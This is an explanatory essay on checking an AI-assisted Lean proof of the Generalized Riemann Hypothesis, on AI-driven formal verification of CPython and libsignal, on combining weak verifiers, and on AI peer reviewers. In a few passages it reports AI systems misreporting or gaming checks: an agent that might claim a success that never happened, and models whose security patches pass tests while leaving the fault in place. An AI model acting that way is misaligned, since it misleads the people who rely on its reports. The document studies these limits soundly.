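Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs commands on a computer. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, also used it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein reports that he compiled the archive that Alpöge had published, listed the axioms, replayed every file through Lean's kernel and ran nanoda. All four checks finished without errors on November 21.

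Claude helped to find the proof, ran two of the most detailed sets of checks and, under Breitner's supervision, wrote con-leche. An AI agent could check the wrong file, misread an error message or report a success that never happened. Two agents built on the same model might make the same mistake, so Rubinstein's run gives less assurance that the checks were run correctly than a run by hand would have.

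However, this risk applies only to people who rely on the published reports. Sutherland posted the exported proof, the logs, the commands and a hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file). Running comparator on the export takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took under four minutes on 64 threads. Few laptops could run either check, but a rented server could. Anyone who runs the commands and reads the output themselves no longer depends on Claude to run the check, and if they use nanoda, they also avoid relying on a checker that Claude wrote.

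By the time of the joint statement, dozens of people had reported compiling the archive and getting the same export. It is unclear how many of them used Claude Code. If they all did, and copied the same commands, their reports would provide less evidence than the same number of independent checks. A few people working without it would remove most of this concern, because anyone could easily have demonstrated a failed compilation or a rejection by nanoda.

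### A proof more than 200 times shorter

Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a far shorter Lean version of the proof on November 25. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and an edition meant to be more readable has about 300,000. The theorem statements are identical to those in the original.

The smaller size allowed the checks that had been too slow before to finish. Rubinstein ran comparator in its strictest mode on the compact edition, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it. He counts the official kernel and its paranoid variant as two, and the other four are nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The computers he used don't allow comparator's sandbox, so he ran comparator without it, but Sutherland's runs inside the sandbox gave the same result. Since the statements are the same in both editions, the missing verdicts on the original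 export no longer matter much to anyone who only wants to know whether the theorems are true.

The new version is a rewriting of the original, so a flaw in the original could have survived. But trying to shorten the proof also tested for one kind of flaw. A proof that exploited a kernel bug would need only the exploit and a line or two to reach the Riemann hypothesis, and cutting the Collatz "disproof" down to its exploit had taken only three days. Sernau and colleagues tried to make this proof as short as they could and still needed 76,000 lines. They might have missed a hidden exploit, so this is only moderate evidence against one, but another kernel can't provide this kind of evidence.

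A person could also, in principle, read the compact edition. At 100 lines an hour, it would take 760 hours, or 19 working weeks. At the same speed, the original would take 85 years of 2,000 working hours each.

### The dispute over a proof nobody has read

Some critics accept that the checks were thorough but deny that they are enough. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians must be able to understand a proof's ideas and share them. Mathematicians often rely on one another's results, but a proof lets anyone check the argument for themselves, which isn't possible if nobody can follow it.

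Proofs and Prompts published a related objection by Benjamin Friedman a week before the Riemann proof appeared. Friedman calls belief in Lean an appeal to authority, and explains that people who stop at its certificate miss the understanding mathematicians gain by doubting a claim. For example, someone who tries to imagine a straight line meeting a circle at three points soon sees why it can't meet the circle at more than two. Lean checks a proof as strictly as a human sceptic would, but its acceptance of the proof doesn't give anyone that insight.

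A mathematician who downloads the export and runs nanoda doesn't have to take the word of Alpöge, Claude or Sutherland, but still has to trust a program. De Toffoli and Duede might reply that a person can, at least in principle, check all of an ordinary proof. The same is true of the Lean proof, since every step follows a fixed rule and someone with unlimited time could work through it by hand. If "in principle" is limited to what a person could do in one lifetime, the original proof fails the test, although the compact edition may pass. The stronger part of their objection is that someone could verify all 76,000 lines one by one and still have no idea why the theorem is true.

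Mathematicians need confidence that a theorem is true for some purposes and an understanding of why it is true for others. Thousands of published results begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can use those results without the assumption if they know the hypothesis is true, and the Lean proof gives them that knowledge, but they need to understand the proof's method to adapt it to other problems.

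A proof can also be readable or reliable without being both. Masullo's 940-page draft on the generalized hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's proof. People could read the draft, but AI-assisted readers soon reported problems in it, so it gave much weaker grounds for believing the hypothesis than Alpöge's unreadable proof. Torres reports that the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them. A proof that solutions of the Euler equations for fluids can break down was readable, a similar one for the Navier–Stokes equations was readable but incomplete, and Alpöge's existed only in Lean.

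Even so, understanding a proof can expose a wrong definition that every kernel would accept, and a checked proof can help people understand the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and links each to the Lean source. It traces the main difficulty to one estimate, an upper bound on certain weighted sums over primes. Fairly well-understood steps then lead from this bound to the hypothesis. A reader who doubts one of the guide's explanations can consult the Lean code.

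Progress on a full explanation has been slower. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page working draft, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, that presents the argument for the zeta function in the style of classical number theory. The draft reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. According to Maier, as of late November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

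In an older form of this dispute, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that belief in a proof comes from a social process. They opposed plans to prove computer programs correct, and they expected such proofs to be so long and dull that mathematicians would never read, discuss or simplify them.

The Riemann proof fits only part of that prediction. Within a week, people had rebuilt it, run different checkers on it, shortened it more than 200 times and begun to map its ideas. This social process gave people good reason to believe the theorem, as Pollack had argued independent checking could. But in the process De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, mathematicians also passed ideas to one another. That had barely begun in November, and running more kernels would not have helped the ideas spread.

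## Software, science and other claims that a formal checker cannot settle alone

Anyone who doubts the Riemann hypothesis can rent a server and run nanoda on the exported proof. Few other claims come with a proof that a program can check, and how much extra checkers help depends on the evidence available to them.

Some claims have a certificate, something that lets a simple program confirm them. If someone says that 8,051 isn't prime, the certificate is 83 × 97, and one multiplication confirms the claim. A formal proof is also a certificate, only much longer. Most software has no certificate, but people can run it on many inputs and compare the results with what they expected. For most claims about the world, such as that a drug works, readers can only weigh the evidence, and careful readers can disagree.

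A claim can be easier to certify than its denial. An input that crashes a program is a certificate that the program has a bug, but no single input can show that it has none.

### A Lean copy of Python

People can sometimes get a certificate for software by proving things about it. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, describe an attempt to do this for CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Each function goes through four steps:

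1. An AI agent, running on the Claude model Opus 5.5, rewrites the function in Lean, following the original line by line.
2. It runs the copy and real Python on at least 50,000 tricky inputs. Any disagreement means that the copy is wrong.
3. It states something that should always be true of the function and proves it in Lean. If the statement turns out to be false, it proves that instead.
4. A second agent, which didn't do the work, compares the result with the original and tries to break it.

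By November 9, 4,071 functions had passed, which is about 16% of the CPython code that has anything to check.

A theorem about the copy holds for the original only if the two behave alike in every case the theorem covers. Lean can't check this, because its kernel checks only proofs about the copy. One of the functions, for example, counts the numbers in a range, such as the five numbers from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 2. The original C code uses numbers that wrap around to zero past a certain size, and so does the copy. A copy with ordinary whole numbers would have been easier to prove correct, but the proof would not have covered the main risk, that wrapping could make the count wrong. The published copy matches the C code only on some computers. Its numbers wrap around at 2⁶⁴, but on Windows the C type used has 32 bits, so the original wraps around at 2³².

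The developers of Pyrefly, a tool that checks types in Python code, similarly warn that a proof about their Lean model of Python is not automatically a proof about Python itself. The model omits much of the language.

Testing gives some assurance that a copy is faithful. If the copy were wrong on one in 10,000 inputs of the kind tested, 50,000 random tests would reveal this 99% of the time, but if it were wrong on one in a million, they would reveal it only 5% of the time. Inputs chosen to expose errors improve the odds, but only for errors that somebody thought to look for. The copy of Python's fast JSON encoder, which turns data into text, treated every request for memory as successful. Real computers can run out of memory, so Lean accepted a theorem that was wrong about Python. Andrews and Zhang now also run every accepted statement against real Python, and this caught several valid proofs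 of statements that were wrong about Python.

Weak theorems were a bigger problem. At first, Andrews and Zhang asked the agents to prove at least one thing about every function. A separate review then found that fewer than half of the functions it checked had adequate theorems, even though every proof was correct. A typical theorem stated that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes. The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could satisfy the same theorem. For example, a theorem that the range function always returns the right count would rule out versions that crash, return 0 for very large numbers, or are off by one when counting down.

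| Step | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the copy against real Python | Copying mistakes that affect the tested inputs | Differences on inputs that nobody tried |
| Lean's kernel | False statements about the copy | True statements that say little, and any statement about a wrong copy |
| Review by a second agent | Weak theorems and unrealistic simplifications | Mistakes that both agents overlook |
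| Running accepted statements on real Python | Theorems that hold for the copy but not for Python | Exceptions too rare to come up |

The review step rejected many functions. In the file that defines Python's types, it accepted none of the 142 functions in the first round, 2 in the second, 41 in the third, 130 in the fourth and 135 in the fifth. Acceptance isn't final. In another file, the number of accepted functions reached 35 out of 39 in the third round, fell to 29 in the seventh and ended at 37 in the ninth. The number falls when a reviewer finds that an accepted proof is wrong about real Python and removes everything that relied on it. So some of the 4,071 accepted functions will probably fail a later review.

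The project also produced 418 bug reports. Most concern small faults, but about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. A report still has to be confirmed. In *Systematically finding bugs in Python C extensions (575+ confirmed so far)*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, a contributor who had used a different AI tool on CPython found false alarms and duplicates among that tool's reports. But CPython's maintainers can test a crash report by running the code in it.

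### Proofs about the code that runs

The problem of an unfaithful copy disappears if the proof is about the program itself. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the unmodified machine code of libsignal, which implements the encryption of the messaging app Signal. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. These rest on about 26,000 trusted lines, which state the security properties and describe how the processor carries out each instruction. A mistake in the trusted lines could make the result meaningless, but people could read them all in about 260 hours at 100 lines an hour.

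Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes similar proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs establish that a program exits normally, without crashing or misusing memory, but not that it returns the right answer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 specified entry points, with inputs under 64 megabytes, running on a modelled processor and operating system.

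People who rely on a verified program need to know what the proof leaves out. The Ethereum Foundation has described gaps in the formal verification of a system from the company Succinct. Some were known limitations, but people discovered others only later.

Often the missing requirement was never written down, and more elaborate checking can't make up for not knowing what the program should do. A logic bug is behaviour that breaks such an implicit rule, for example that customers can't see one another's orders. These bugs usually don't crash the program, so automatic tools have nothing to detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for them, and the simplest methods worked best.

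Tests also become less reliable when an AI system writes code to pass them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious security faults under various conditions. Both models had a low rate of complete repairs. They often added fragile code that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place, and sometimes changed how the program behaved.

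### Combining many weak verifiers

Many questions have a right answer but no proof that a program could check or test that it could run. A common approach is to have a model write many answers and use AI verifiers to choose one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four sets of questions about mathematics, science and general academic subjects. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and up to 33 verifiers scored them. The researchers' system, Weaver, gives more weight to the verifiers it estimates to be more accurate.

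| How the answer is chosen | Average share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer, with no verifier | 72.2% |
| One top-ranked verifier | 72.7% |
| Equal average of ten top-ranked verifiers | 69.1% |
| Multi-agent verification | 71.6% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver beat the single verifier by 15 percentage points and choosing the most common answer by 15.5. That verifier ranked first on a different benchmark, so it wasn't necessarily the best for these questions. Multi-agent verification combines verifiers that each examine one aspect of an answer. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that adding diverse verifiers improved results in several fields. In the comparison with Weaver, however, the method did slightly worse than choosing the most common answer.

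An equally weighted average of ten verifiers did worse than one verifier alone. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026), which applies Weaver to checking layouts, explains that with equal votes, inaccurate verifiers can cancel out accurate ones. Suppose three verifiers make errors independently, and one is right 90% of the time while the other two are each right 60% of the time. Their majority vote is right only 79% of the time. If the other two were each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 93% of the time, so voting helps only when the other voters are accurate enough.

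Choosing good weights requires knowing how accurate each verifier is, which is hard without an answer key. Weaver uses correct labels for only 1% of the questions and estimates the rest from how often the verifiers agree. In the simplest case, half of the answers are correct, each verifier is equally likely to misjudge correct and wrong ones, and their errors are conditionally independent. If *g*₁₂ is the rate at which verifiers 1 and 2 agree, and so on for the other pairs, then:

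(2 × accuracy of verifier 1 − 1)² = (2*g*₁₂ − 1)(2*g*₁₃ − 1) / (2*g*₂₃ − 1)

If verifiers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 58% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 56% of the time, verifier 1 must be right 90% of the time.

The method can fail badly when verifiers share mistakes. Suppose verifiers 2 and 3 are both right 60% of the time but always give the same verdict, while verifier 1 is still right 90% of the time. The formula then estimates an accuracy of 100% for verifiers 2 and 3 and 58% for verifier 1, because it treats agreement between verifiers as evidence that they are right.

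Real verifiers aren't independent enough for the basic method. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *FUSE* that an older system based on this idea did worse than an equal average in seven of ten comparisons. Their own system first adjusts the score at which each verifier counts as accepting an answer, so that groups of three verifiers look as independent as possible. It did about as well as Weaver without using any labels showing which answers are correct, but it was no better than an equal average on a set of hard olympiad problems.

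Shared mistakes also limit the value of adding verifiers. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues increased the number of verifiers from one to 15, adding the most accurate first, performance improved by up to 8.5%, but each addition helped less than the one before. They attribute this to verifiers having similar biases on hard questions. They also explored fitting Weaver separately to groups of questions sorted by the observed ratio of correct to wrong answers, which someone without an answer key wouldn't know.

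### AI reviewers of scientific papers

A scientific paper contains both claims that a program can check, such as calculations, and claims that call for judgement. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave the copies to 12 AI reviewers. The errors ranged from typos and changed signs to citations that reversed the cited paper's findings.

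The most layered reviewer was the researchers' own system, Skepthical. It combines general readings by models from several companies with separate modules that fetch cited papers, check algebra and run code. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors, and a single call to GPT-5.5 with the same detailed instructions found 61.3%. But GPT-5.5 found 68.9% with a much shorter prompt that only listed the kinds of error to look for, and the difference between that and Skepthical's result could easily be chance. In the machine-learning papers, Skepthical found 76.7%, and GPT-5.5 found 81.1% with the detailed instructions and 76.1% with the short prompt.

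The extra layers helped most when they supplied new information. Skepthical caught 47% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while no other system caught more than 29%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models had already been trained on more of that literature.

Reviewers with different methods also missed different errors. For citation and numerical errors, Skepthical's catches were almost uncorrelated with those of Claude Code, which wrote its own scripts to check calculations. The published rates imply that the two together would have missed about 2% of the numerical errors, compared with 9% for Claude Code alone. They would still have missed about 40% of the citation errors, because neither was good at finding them.

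Few objections to clean copies were clearly false, at 2.8% for Skepthical in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems. AI models made most of these judgements, and the only human check covered detections in a single paper.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the gain came from using different systems. Pooling them also creates a lot of work, because the 11 systems in the published results made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong.

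If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss any of the 100 errors would have been under 2%. In fact, all 11 missed the same seven errors, each of which was an omission. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about whether it reported every measure. Without these statements, a careful referee would have asked whether the researchers had tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

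Planted errors may differ from the ones scientists make, so it also helps to have experts judge complete reviews. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than the human reviewers, but the AI reviewers' points were less often correct. On nearly half of the papers, the scientists thought GPT-5.2's review was at least as good as the best human review. Journals could therefore benefit from an AI review as long as an editor or author checks its objections.

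### What no reviewer can find in the paper

A referee who notices a missing detail can ask for it, but can't recover it by rereading the paper. False data are harder to detect because the paper may show no sign of them. If a technician swapped two sets of samples, the paper can still have correct calculations, accurate citations and well-argued conclusions. By the data-processing inequality, reviewers who see only the paper can't learn more about the world from it than it contains, however many of them there are.

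Suppose that 500 of 1,000 claims in a field are true, and that 50 of the false ones come with data that look just as they would if the claim were true, because of chance, a laboratory mistake or fraud. Perfect reviewers would accept the 500 true claims and those 50 false ones, so an accepted claim would have a 91% chance of being true, however many reviewers checked it. If another laboratory then repeated the experiments behind the accepted claims, and succeeded for 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, 450 true claims and five false ones would remain. A claim that passed both review and replication would have a 99% chance of being true.

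A formal proof doesn't remove this limit. The Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up settles a question about the equations, but only experiments can show whether real fluids follow the equations under such extreme conditions.

New evidence also has to be independent of the old. Reanalysing the raw data can expose a miscalculated average, but not swapped samples. Repeating the experiment in a second laboratory can expose the swap. But if both laboratories use the same contaminated chemical or faulty public database, the second may well confirm the first one's mistake.
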